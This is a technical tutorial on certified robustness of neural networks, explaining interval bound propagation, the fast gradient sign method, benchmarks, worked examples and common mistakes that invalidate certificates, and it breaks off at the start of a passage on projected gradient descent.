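# Interval bound propagation and fast gradient sign attacks in certifying and training robust neural networks

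## What robust training tries to guarantee

Interval bound propagation (IBP) and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) require little computation and show how a neural network behaves when its input changes slightly. IBP gives a range for each output that holds for every allowed change to the input. FGSM gives a single altered input that is likely to cause a wrong answer. Researchers use both to train image classifiers that withstand small, deliberate changes to a picture. With IBP, they can also try to prove mathematically that no such change alters the classifier's answer.

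A picture altered in this way is an adversarial example. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attribute such inputs to "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" that make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. One of their networks for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples they made for it, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Random noise does far less damage, because its effects on a neuron tend to cancel out.

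*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) describes an arms race in which each early defence for classifiers worked only until somebody designed an attack against it. Attackers had broken many of the defences in papers at one leading conference before its review period ended. Researchers therefore want a guarantee that covers every attack of a given kind, including those nobody has invented yet.

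### The perturbation box

Such a guarantee needs an exact statement of which changes it covers. The usual choice is a box around the original input x:

B(x, ε) = all inputs x′ with |x′_j − x_j| ≤ ε for every input value j

The perturbation radius ε is the most that any single input value may change. The allowed inputs form a box around the original input, called an ℓ∞ ball because the ℓ∞ norm measures a change by its largest absolute entry.

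A common setting is ε = 8/255. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale becomes 1/255. At this radius, each colour value can move up or down by as much as eight steps, independently of the others, so a value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 such values. Even if they move only in whole steps, the box holds up to 17^3072 images (a number with nearly 3,800 digits), too many to check one at a time.

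The box is a convention that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) adopted in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* as a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person", leaving better notions of similarity to future work. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel usually moves it outside the box, where the guarantee does not apply.

What should hold inside the box is that the network's answer stays right. A classifier computes one score, or logit, per class and predicts the class with the highest. Write f_i(x′) for the score of class i and y for the correct class. The logit difference for a wrong class i is

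z_i(x′) = f_y(x′) − f_i(x′)

and the prediction is right when all these differences are positive. The network is locally robust at x if they are positive for every x′ in B(x, ε). "Locally" matters here, because the property belongs to one network, one image and one radius. Robustness at a thousand test images does not imply it at the next one.

### The training problem and why nobody solves it exactly

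Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make a loss L, a number that is large when the answer is bad, small on average over the training data. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss at each image with the largest loss anywhere in its box:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over x′ in B(x, ε) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

The inner maximum is the worst-case loss, and finding it means finding the strongest possible attack on the network. The outer minimisation trains the network against these attacks.

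The inner maximum is hard to compute. Most networks in this field use the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If we fix which ReLUs receive positive numbers and which receive negative ones, the network becomes a linear function, and finding its smallest logit difference is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But n ReLUs allow up to 2^n such patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested their solver, Reluplex, on aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, whereas the standard image network in certified training has about 230,000.

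Katz and colleagues also stated that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. A "yes" answer to an NP-complete problem is easy to check given the evidence, but no known method finds the answer quickly in every case. Here the question is whether any allowed input produces a forbidden output, so the answer for a robust network is "no". Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out gaps in the original proof, which relied on guessing a violating input without showing that such an input can always be written down in reasonable length. They repaired the proof and found that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

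NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and solvers often do better in practice. Katz and colleagues, for example, could ignore many of the ReLUs during their searches. But training requires solving the inner maximisation for every image on every pass through the data. A typical schedule makes 260 passes over 50,000 images, which comes to 13 million maximisations. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) gave an exact solver up to ten minutes per test image. If every maximisation took that long, one training run would last almost 250 years.

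Mądry and colleagues were more optimistic about the inner problem. They attacked their networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient-sign steps and returns to the box after each. When they started it from 100,000 random points for each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that gradient methods solve the inner problem well enough for training, but conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist. Gowal and colleagues give an example. On a small network at ε = 0.1, PGD with 200 steps and ten random restarts failed to change the network's classification of an image of an eight. Exhaustive search then found an image in the same box that the network classified as a two. PGD can therefore supply good training examples even though its failure to find a worse one is poor evidence that none exists.

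### A loss between two bounds

Since the worst-case loss itself is out of reach, training methods replace it with something smaller or something larger. Both substitutes are easiest to see in cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. Its usual form is −log( e^(f_y) / Σ e^(f_i) ), where the sum runs over all classes. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(f_y) gives the form that De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, use:

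L = log( 1 + Σ over wrong classes i of e^(−z_i) )

The loss depends only on the logit differences z_i, and it falls whenever any of them rises. If we have a lower bound on each z_i that holds everywhere in the box, replacing each z_i with its bound makes every term of the sum at least as large as it is at any allowed input, so the result is at least the worst-case loss. When the bounds come from IBP, which propagates a lower and an upper bound for every neuron through the network layer by layer, the result is the IBP loss. It can exceed the worst-case loss even if every lower bound is exact, because the z_i may reach their minimums at different inputs.

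The bound from below needs less argument. An attack returns one particular input, and the loss there, the adversarial loss, cannot exceed the maximum over the box as long as the input lies in the box. (Some attacks used in training step outside it, and then the inequality can fail.) Together:

adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ IBP loss

The rest of robust training with these two tools depends on this line. The following example illustrates it with made-up numbers for a network with three classes.

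| Source of the logit differences | Against wrong class A | Against wrong class B | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 1.8 | 3.9 | 0.17 |
| Image returned by an attack | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.47 |
| IBP lower bounds over the box | −0.5 | 1.2 | 1.08 |

The worst-case loss lies between 0.47 and 1.08. The attack failed, since both differences are still positive at the image it returned, but a better attack might succeed. The bounds rule out class B, whose difference is always at least 1.2. For class A they allow a difference of −0.5, which may or may not occur at a real input, so the case is undecided. The attack would have disproved robustness if it had returned an image with a negative difference. A lower bound of 0.1 for class A would have proved robustness for the entire box, without running an attack.

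Wong and Kolter describe the same asymmetry for a tighter bound than IBP's. When their test is used to detect adversarial examples among new images, it flags every one within the radius, but it may also flag harmless images.

The value of the loss can sometimes be enough to prove robustness. At a misclassified input, at least one z_i is zero or negative, so its term e^(−z_i) is at least 1 and the cross-entropy is at least log 2, about 0.69. An IBP loss below 0.69 therefore proves robustness, while an adversarial loss below 0.69 proves only that the network correctly classifies the one input where the loss was computed.

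### Three accuracies

Papers summarise a network with up to three test-set percentages. Clean accuracy, which some authors call "standard" or "natural" accuracy, is the share of unperturbed images the network classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a named attack. The attack's name is part of the measurement because a network that withstands one attack may still fall to a stronger or unseen one, as De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) stress in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which somebody has proved that the classification is correct throughout the box. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports all three, which makes a network much easier to judge than any one alone.

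For the same network, images and radius, certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under any attack that stays in the box. A proof for an image covers every input in its box, including the one the attack returns, so the network also classifies every certified image correctly under the attack. The box also contains the original image, so certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy either. The true robust accuracy, which nobody can compute for large networks, lies between the certified accuracy and the lowest accuracy under any attack. If a table breaks this order, it contains an error or compares results for different images or radii.

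Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier and its time limit. When their exact solver ran out of time on an image, Gowal and colleagues fell back on a linear relaxation, a simplified version of the problem. If that also failed to settle the case, they counted the image as attackable, so their figures may understate the robustness of their networks. Certified figures may also overstate robustness, because most proofs treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, whereas computers round. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) warns that rounding alone can break such certificates.

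Networks' measured accuracy under attack is much higher than the accuracy anyone can prove. In 2023 De Palma, Bunel and colleagues cited an empirical robust accuracy of 57.70% at ε = 4/255 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The best certified accuracy they could cite was 9.54%, on a version with smaller images and at ε = 1/255. They raised it to 13.30%.

### Benchmarks and the standard network

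Most published comparisons use four image collections. De Palma and colleagues (2023) describe them and test at these radii:

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Training images | Evaluation images | Radius ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28, grey | 10 (digits) | 60,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 and 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32, colour | 10 (aeroplanes, cars and so on) | 50,000 | 10,000 | 2/255 and 8/255 |
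| TinyImageNet | 64×64, colour | 200 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1/255 |
| ImageNet64 (reduced ImageNet) | 64×64, colour | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 | 1/255 |

The MNIST radii are much larger than the others, with 0.3 equal to more than 76 steps out of 255. They are reasonable because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper and, as Goodfellow and colleagues observe, people can still read the digits after changes of about that size. The best methods certify over 98% of MNIST test images at 0.1 and over 93% at 0.3, so these results do little to distinguish them. CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is much harder, with certified accuracies around 35% for standard ReLU networks. Methods often rank differently at 2/255 and 8/255, so a claim about CIFAR-10 is hard to interpret without a radius.

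The usual design is CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network that Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, call the de facto standard for evaluating certified training. It has five convolutional layers with 3×3 filters, two with 64 filters each and three with 128, followed by a fully connected layer of 512 units and an output layer with one unit per class. The third convolution halves the width and height of the image, and on the two datasets with 64×64 images the fifth halves them again. Every layer except the last is followed by batch normalisation, which rescales values using statistics of the current batch of images, and a ReLU. Gowal and colleagues used the same layout without batch normalisation as their "large" network, and counted 230,000 hidden units and 17 million parameters on CIFAR-10. That is small compared with current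 image models, and results on CNN7 are weak evidence about much larger networks.

Work on a certified network starts with computing the bounds, since both the IBP loss and the simplest certificates need them. Gowal and colleagues estimate that this takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. An attack then provides the adversarial loss, and training minimises one of the two losses or a mixture of them. Verification follows training, when there is time for slower methods such as branch-and-bound, which splits an undecided case into easier ones and can resolve many of the images that IBP cannot decide.

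## Computing guaranteed output bounds with interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If one plank is 2 to 3 metres long and another is 4 to 6, their combined length is 6 to 9 metres. Ramon Moore set out the theory in a 1966 book, and two 2018 papers used it to train robust networks. Gowal and colleagues called their method interval bound propagation (IBP). Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, derived the same intervals from abstract interpretation, a theory from the 1970s for proving facts about computer programs without running them on every input. Their "Box domain" is the same method as IBP, as *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) notes.

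### The rule for each kind of layer

IBP starts from the perturbation box and works out a new box after every layer, with one interval per neuron. An interval has a lower bound l and an upper bound u, or equivalently a centre μ = (l + u)/2 and a radius r = (u − l)/2. At the input, the centre is the image itself and the radius is ε for every value. (Pixels cannot go below 0 or above 1, so one may also cut the intervals off there, which shrinks the box around very dark and very bright pixels.)

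A fully connected layer computes Wv + b from its input v, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of biases. Its box follows from the affine rule:

μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

Here |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. The rule follows from considering one neuron with weights w_j and inputs v_j = μ_j + d_j, where each d_j lies between −r_j and r_j. The output differs from its central value by the sum of all w_j d_j. This sum is largest when each d_j has magnitude r_j and the same sign as w_j, so its maximum is the sum of all |w_j| r_j. The bias shifts the interval without changing its width.

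The activation functions ReLU, tanh and sigmoid never decrease as their input rises, so we can compute their output bounds by applying the function to the input bounds l and u separately. Some newer activations, such as SiLU, fall before they rise. Their minimum can lie inside the interval, so we also need to check for it when computing the lower bound.

A convolution is an affine layer that uses the same small set of weights across the image, so its bounds follow the affine rule. The output centre is the input centre convolved with the filters, plus the bias. The output radius is the input radius convolved with the absolute values of the filters, without the bias.

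Batch normalisation (BatchNorm) is also affine at test time, because it then uses a fixed mean m and standard deviation s for each channel. It computes γ(v − m)/s + β, where γ and β are learned. Applying this formula to the old centre gives the new centre, and the radius is multiplied by |γ|/s. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, point out that a standard deviation below 1 widens the bounds unless |γ| is small enough to compensate.

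The centre-and-radius form needs two matrix multiplications per affine layer, whereas working directly with l and u would need four. Bounding the outputs therefore takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. When Gowal and colleagues trained their smallest network on MNIST, each epoch took 3.5 seconds with the bounds and 1.5 seconds without.

### Why the bounds hold for every allowed input

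For every allowed input x′, the true output of every layer lies in the box that IBP computes for that layer. The proof is by induction. The claim holds at the input because the starting box is B(x, ε). Suppose it holds for some layer, so the true activations at x′ lie in that layer's box. The rule for the next layer gives the smallest and largest values each neuron takes over that box, so the next layer's activations at x′ lie between those bounds, and the claim holds there too. So if the lower bound on every logit difference is positive, no input in B(x, ε) is misclassified.

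The induction requires only that each interval contain every value the neuron can take. An interval that is too wide still meets this requirement, so bounds can be valid but too loose to be useful. *Fanoos* (2020), a paper on explaining the behaviour of learned systems, uses the same induction and notes that networks with loops need more elaborate methods in general.

### A network small enough to check by hand

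The following network has two inputs, two hidden units and two classes:

a1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

a2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

correct logit = 2·a2 − 0.5

other logit = a1 + 0.5·a2

Subtracting the logits gives z = 1.5·a2 − a1 − 0.5. At the input (0.6, 0.4), a1 = 0.2, a2 = 1 and z = 0.8, so the network classifies this input correctly. The table shows two boxes propagated through the network.

| Quantity | Clean value | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
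|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| x2 | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| x1 − x2 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| x1 + x2 | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| a1 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.6 |
| a2 | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| IBP lower bound on z | | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| True minimum of z | | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The lower bound on z uses the lowest value of a2 and the highest value of a1. At ε = 0.1, the bound is 1.5·0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3, which proves the network robust for the entire box. At ε = 0.2, it is 1.5·0.6 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the bound no longer proves robustness.

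The network is in fact robust at ε = 0.2. When x1 is at least x2, z simplifies to 0.5·x1 + 2.5·x2 − 0.5, which reaches its minimum of 0.2 when both inputs are as small as possible, at (0.4, 0.2). When x1 is less than x2, a1 is zero and z stays above 0.7.

At radius ε, the IBP bound is 0.8 − 5ε, so it certifies this input up to ε = 0.16, while the true minimum, 0.8 − 3ε, stays positive up to about 0.27. In a real network the bound is not linear in ε, but it usually falls steadily as ε grows, so a root-finding algorithm can locate the radius where it reaches zero. *Adaptive Certified Training* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2023) does this for every training image and usually needs two to four iterations.

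### Merging the last layer with the subtraction

The example subtracted the logits before bounding the result, which gives a tighter bound than the more natural approach of bounding each logit and then subtracting. With the second approach at ε = 0.2, the correct logit is at least 2·0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7 and the other is at most 0.6 + 0.5·1.4 = 1.3, so the lower bound on their difference is −0.6 instead of −0.2. This bound is looser because it uses a2 = 0.6 for one logit and a2 = 1.4 for the other, although a2 has only one value at a time.

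To avoid this, we merge the last affine layer with the subtraction. If w_y and w_i are the last layer's weights for the correct class and for wrong class i, then z_i has weights w_y − w_i and bias b_y − b_i. The affine rule gives

lower bound on z_i = (w_y − w_i)·μ + b_y − b_i − |w_y − w_i|·r

Bounding the logits separately would subtract (|w_y| + |w_i|)·r, which is never smaller than |w_y − w_i|·r. The two amounts differ only through hidden units whose weights have the same sign in both logits. Each such unit adds twice its smaller absolute weight times its radius to the difference. In the example, only a2 has weights of the same sign, 2 and 0.5. Its radius is 0.4, so bounding the logits separately lowers the bound by 2·0.5·0.4 = 0.4, from −0.2 to −0.6.

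Gowal and colleagues found that training with the merged layer helps slightly but consistently, mostly in small networks. It adds almost no computation with ten classes, so there is little reason to leave it out.

### Where the looseness comes from

Merging does not remove the remaining gap between −0.2 and 0.2. The IBP bound combines a1 = 0.6 with a2 = 0.6, but the network reaches a1 = 0.6 only at the input (0.8, 0.2) and a2 = 0.6 only at (0.4, 0.2), so no single input produces both. IBP combines them anyway because two separate intervals contain no information about which values occur together, a limitation known as the dependency problem of interval arithmetic.

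We can also see why the bound is loose by following each input to the output. Raising x1 by 0.1 raises 1.5·a2 by 0.15 and a1 by 0.1, so z rises by only 0.05. IBP adds the two effects as if they moved z in the same direction and allows for a change of 0.25. For x2 the effects do move z in the same direction, so 0.25 is correct. Over both inputs, IBP allows for a total change of 5ε, while the true maximum is 3ε.

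Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, turn this into a general formula. For a network of L affine layers without activations, the smallest possible output box and the IBP box have the same centre and the radii

smallest box: |W_L ··· W_2 W_1| ε

IBP box: |W_L| ··· |W_2| |W_1| ε

where ε stands for a vector with ε in every entry. In the upper line, positive and negative effects cancel before we take absolute values. In the lower line they cannot. The ratio of the two radii is the tightness, 1 for exact bounds and near 0 for useless ones. ReLU networks have a local version, which leaves out the units that are off at the given input. In the example it is 3/5.

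The bounds are exact when, for each input and output, all the paths between them have the same sign. Few networks come close to this. If two square layers of size d satisfy this condition and have no zeros in the relevant places, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in their product are free, or 19 of 100 when d = 10. Requiring exact bounds therefore leaves the network much less freedom to fit its data.

### How the error grows with depth

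Each layer's rule gives the smallest box containing the layer's outputs for the box it starts from. But that starting box already contains points no input can reach, and the next layer adds more. For example, when a square is rotated by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square. Another 45-degree rotation makes the square upright again, but IBP rotates the larger box and puts a new box around it, so its result is twice as wide as the square. After eight rotations, the square is back where it started and the IBP box is 16 times too wide. Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect.

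IBP's overestimate grows much faster in high dimensions. *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) studies random orthogonal layers, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. Each layer multiplies the width of the IBP box by about √(2n/π), where n is the number of neurons. With 100 neurons the factor is about 8, so after seven layers the IBP box is about two million times as wide as the input box. The smallest box that holds the true outputs is only about 8 times as wide as the input box, because seven orthogonal layers in a row are equivalent to one.

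Ordinary random weights behave similarly. Mao and colleagues show that two linear layers with 500 units between them have a tightness of about 0.056 at initialization, so the IBP interval is about 18 times as wide as the exact one. Tightness falls with the square root of the network's width and exponentially with its depth. Making all the weights smaller doesn't change the tightness, because it shrinks both intervals by the same factor.

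Ordinary training does little to reduce this looseness, because the usual loss doesn't reward paths that agree in sign. Neither does adversarial training, which uses individual images rather than intervals. On a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.001 after PGD training at ε = 2/255 and 0.007 at 8/255. At a tightness of 0.001, a perturbation that changes a logit difference by 0.5 can appear to change it by 500. In Krukowski and colleagues' experiments on ordinarily trained networks, the IBP bounds on a class's probability were often just 0 and 1.

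Networks trained on the IBP loss reached 0.80 and 0.98 in the same comparison, so the looseness of the bounds depends on the weights, and training can remove most of it. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that ReLU networks with precise interval bounds can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Their proof does not provide a way to find these networks by training.

A stronger verifier may still fail to certify a network that was not trained for certification. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) ran a complete verifier on PGD-trained CNN7 networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It certified none of the first ten images on any benchmark they tried, though the CIFAR-10 network for ε = 2/255 withstood strong attacks on 72% of the test set.

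### Arithmetics that keep track of shared inputs

Krukowski and colleagues tested two older techniques from numerical analysis that keep the information about shared inputs that interval arithmetic loses. Both are exact for affine layers and approximate only the activations.

Affine arithmetic writes every quantity as a constant plus multiples of symbols t1, t2 and so on, each of which lies between −1 and 1. Quantities that depend on the same input share a symbol, so their effects can cancel. In the example at ε = 0.2, we have x1 = 0.6 + 0.2·t1 and x2 = 0.4 + 0.2·t2, which gives

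x1 − x2 = 0.2 + 0.2·t1 − 0.2·t2

x1 + x2 = 1 + 0.2·t1 + 0.2·t2

The sum is always positive, so its ReLU changes nothing. The difference can have either sign. Here Krukowski and colleagues replace the ReLU with a straight line and add a new symbol that covers the largest error of that line. Their formula gives

a1 = 0.24375 + 0.1125·t1 − 0.1125·t2 + 0.13125·t3

and therefore

z = 0.75625 + 0.1875·t1 + 0.4125·t2 − 0.13125·t3

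The smallest value of this expression is 0.025. It is positive, so affine arithmetic certifies the box on which IBP failed. The true minimum is 0.2, and the remaining gap comes from the straight-line approximation.

This requires more memory and time because every ReLU whose input can have either sign adds another symbol, which all later layers must also process. The extra memory and time therefore depend on the network's input and increase with ε.

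Doubleton arithmetic describes a set of activations as a point plus two boxes, with each box multiplied by a matrix. One of these products holds the linear effect of the input, and the other collects the errors from the activations in a coordinate system that the method keeps adjusting to limit wrapping. The computation required grows with the cube of the widest layer's width. On CIFAR-10, the method was too slow for even the small convolutional network.

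The experiments compared output widths for inputs near a decision boundary, using the range of 1,000 random samples as a reference. The two methods gave nearly identical widths, which were much smaller than IBP's and fairly close to the sampled range. The paper recommends affine arithmetic, which was orders of magnitude faster on large networks. The advantage over IBP shrank when the network had been trained on interval bounds with a larger radius, as the tightness figures would suggest. This makes the methods less useful for networks already built for IBP. The paper reports widths rather than certified accuracies, so it does not show how many more images the tighter bounds would certify. DeepZ, an established verifier, had already been using affine arithmetic since 2018. Other verifiers use linear bounds on each neuron, which are also tighter than intervals but take more computation.

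### Recurrent models and longer texts

A recurrent model reads a text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and updates a state of fixed size:

h_t = T_t h_(t−1) + u_t

The matrix T_t determines how the old state carries over, and u_t is what the new token adds. For IBP, every token acts like another layer, so the bounds could explode after a few dozen words. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar prove that whether this happens depends on T_t.

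The recent designs Mamba and minGRU multiply each state value by its own number between 0 and 1. These factors are never negative, so there is no cancellation that would make the IBP bounds loose. Given the intervals for the factors and for u_t, the IBP box is the smallest possible after any number of steps. All the looseness comes from computing those intervals.

Measurements by Xie and Alanwar agree with the theory. They put neutral text in front of film reviews and measured the ratio of IBP's bound on the effect of a tiny perturbation to the true effect. In ten models of this kind, going from 256 to 4,096 tokens of neutral text changed the median ratio by a factor of only 0.69 to 1.06. However, the theory does not predict so little change in networks with several layers. The bounds were loose, with ratios between 508 and 178,000, but certified training reduced the ratio to about 2.

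Wrapping returns in models that rotate their state. In one example from the paper, each step rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 15%. Inputs of size at most ε can never push the state further than 4.7ε from zero, but the IBP box grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, and its radius exceeds 22,000ε after 50 steps. Bounding the state with discs instead of boxes solves this problem, because a rotated disc is still a disc. On two trained models with rotating states, the boxes overstated the effect of a perturbation by a factor of about 10^65 before any neutral text was added, and from 1,024 tokens on they overflowed the number format for almost every review. With discs, the factor stayed near 5,000 to 6,000 at every length.

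IBP also gives loose bounds for LSTMs and GRUs, the older gated recurrent networks. Xie and Alanwar construct an LSTM whose true state stays within a region proportional to ε, while the IBP box ends up at least 0.94 wide however small ε is. In trained models, they perturbed a single token and measured the largest radius that IBP could certify. For a token 16 steps back, the radius was about a ten-thousandth of its value for an adjacent token, and from 128 steps on, IBP certified nothing. Affine arithmetic with up to 2,048 symbols kept at least a tenth of the adjacent-token radius for most reviews, up to 128 steps back in the GRU and 512 in the LSTM.

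For Mamba and minGRU, the paper goes on to certify contexts of unlimited length, provided they repeat. Suppose a state value has a factor with centre a_c, radius a_r and upper bound a_u < 1, and an addition with centre u_c and radius u_r. If these stay the same at each step, the interval for the state settles at

centre c = u_c / (1 − a_c)

radius = (a_r |c| + u_r) / (1 − a_u)

A similar calculation covers a repeated passage of several tokens, and a wider box covers every number of repetitions at once. The amount of computation does not depend on the number of repetitions. On models without certified training, the certificate for every number of repetitions worked for at most 0.5% of reviews. On minGRU models trained on that certificate from the start, with a cap on how long they could retain information, it worked for 72% of reviews at a clean accuracy of 84%. Mamba trained less reliably,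 with two of three runs ending below 78% clean accuracy. All these models have two layers of width 64 and no pretraining, so the results are weak evidence about language models of practical size.

### Mistakes that make a certificate invalid

The proof above covers the mathematical rules but not their implementation. A program that applies them to the wrong box or network can print a meaningless certificate, and several such errors are easy to make.

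- **Wrong scale for ε.** Many networks first subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation. A radius of ε in the original image then becomes ε divided by that deviation. If the deviation is 0.25 and the program applies 8/255 after this step, it certifies only 2/255 in the image. Gowal and colleagues measure ε on images scaled from 0 to 1, and they kept the results of Mirman and colleagues out of their main comparison because different normalisation had led to different radii.
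- **BatchNorm in training mode.** The layer then uses the mean and deviation of the current batch, so an image's logits depend on which other images are in the batch. A bound computed this way does not apply to the network that people will use, which has fixed statistics. Mao, Balauca and Vechev also found faulty BatchNorm code in published training methods, for example statistics that changed more than once before a single update. Those faults harm the training, but a certificate computed afterwards with fixed statistics is still valid.
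- **Passing two corner images through the ordinary network.** The images x − ε and x + ε do not give lower and upper bounds, because negative weights reverse the order. In the example at ε = 0.2, both corners give x1 − x2 = 0.2, while the true range is −0.2 to 0.6.
- **Certifying the predicted class instead of the correct one.** This proves that the answer stays the same, even if it is wrong, and counting such images inflates the certified accuracy.

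A quick test catches many of these errors. It runs the deployed network on random inputs from the box, plus a few from an attack, and checks that every neuron stays within its bounds. A clear violation proves that something is wrong, but the bounds may still be wrong if the test finds no violations.

Rounding errors are harder to test for. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes attacks that exploit them to find adversarial examples inside a certified radius. In theory these attacks should never succeed, but they did in over 50% of cases on random linear classifiers and in 15% on an MNIST network. The certificates came from methods other than plain IBP, but IBP programs also round. To fix the problem, the paper proposes rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

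This makes the bounds correct for the network as a function of exact real numbers, but the deployed network also rounds, so its output depends on the precision and order of the additions. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives a simple example in which 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double. They used this difference to hide a switch in an MNIST network, which then had an accuracy of 98.11% in one precision and 0.11% in the other. None of the verifiers they tested detected the switch. Interval bounds do hold for the deployed network if its calculations always run in the same order and the bounds are computed in that order, with the same precision and rounding rules.

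How much rounding error matters depends on who made the network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates from a verifier that bounds how fast the outputs can change with the input. On three normally trained image networks, false certificates appeared only at radii below about two millionths, and a search of the test images at the usual radii found none. Murray then added huge biases to the last hidden layer and other biases to cancel them, which hardly changes the network in exact arithmetic but magnifies its rounding errors about a million times. The CIFAR-10 network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but 370 of its certificates, 7.9% of the total, were false. Rounding is therefore unlikely to matter to someone certifying their own network at ε = 2/255, but a proof in exact arithmetic is not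 enough for a network from an untrusted source.

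## Generating adversarial inputs with the fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, uses a single gradient to find a perturbed input. The loss at that input is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whereas IBP gives an upper bound.

### From a gradient to a corner of the box

FGSM maximises a linear approximation of the loss. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so that g_j is the rate at which the loss rises with input value j. For a small change δ,

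L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g_1·δ_1 + g_2·δ_2 + … + g_d·δ_d

where d is the number of input values. As in IBP's affine rule, the sum is largest when each δ_j has the greatest allowed magnitude, here ε, and the same sign as its coefficient g_j. The resulting input is

x_FGSM = x + ε · sign(g)

Every input value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε, so the perturbed input is a corner of the box. Programs usually then clip it to the valid pixel range. IBP repeats this calculation at every layer, while FGSM does it once for a linear approximation of the whole network. Effects along different paths through the network can therefore cancel in FGSM, but it gives no guarantee about the rest of the box.

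This perturbation raises the approximate loss by ε times the sum of all |g_j|. If the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image have gradients of equal size, this rise is about 55 times the change that random noise typically produces when it moves each value up or down by ε.

In the two-input network from the previous section, the logit difference near the input (0.6, 0.4) is z = 0.5·x1 + 2.5·x2 − 0.5, so the gradient of z is (0.5, 2.5). The loss log(1 + e^(−z)) falls when z rises, so its gradient has the opposite signs and FGSM lowers both inputs. With ε = 0.2, this gives (0.4, 0.2), where z = 0.2, the true minimum over the box. Both inputs move by 0.2, even though z is five times as sensitive to the second, because FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient component.

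The loss is 0.37 at the original input and 0.60 at the attacked one, while the IBP loss is 0.80. With only one wrong class, the worst-case loss is also 0.60, so the attack's lower bound is exact and the IBP upper bound is loose.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that FGSM is sure to find the worst perturbation if the gradient is constant throughout the box. In the example, the gradient of z changes to (1.5, 1.5) where x1 is less than x2, but both entries stay positive. Lowering both inputs therefore reduces z everywhere in the box, which is enough for FGSM to find the worst perturbation. FGSM can fail when an entry of the gradient changes sign inside the box.

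### The training loop and what it costs

Training on FGSM inputs repeats four steps for each batch of images:

1. Run the network on the batch and backpropagate the loss to the pixels, which gives g.
2. Compute x + ε·sign(g) for every image.
3. Run the network on the altered images and backpropagate the loss to the weights.
4. Update the weights, treating the altered images as fixed data.

Ordinary training needs one gradient pass per batch, meaning a run through the network followed by backpropagation. FGSM training needs two, so an epoch takes about twice as long.

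Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a random point in the box and repeats the gradient step with a smaller step size s:

x_(t+1) = clip( x_t + s · sign(gradient of the loss at x_t) )

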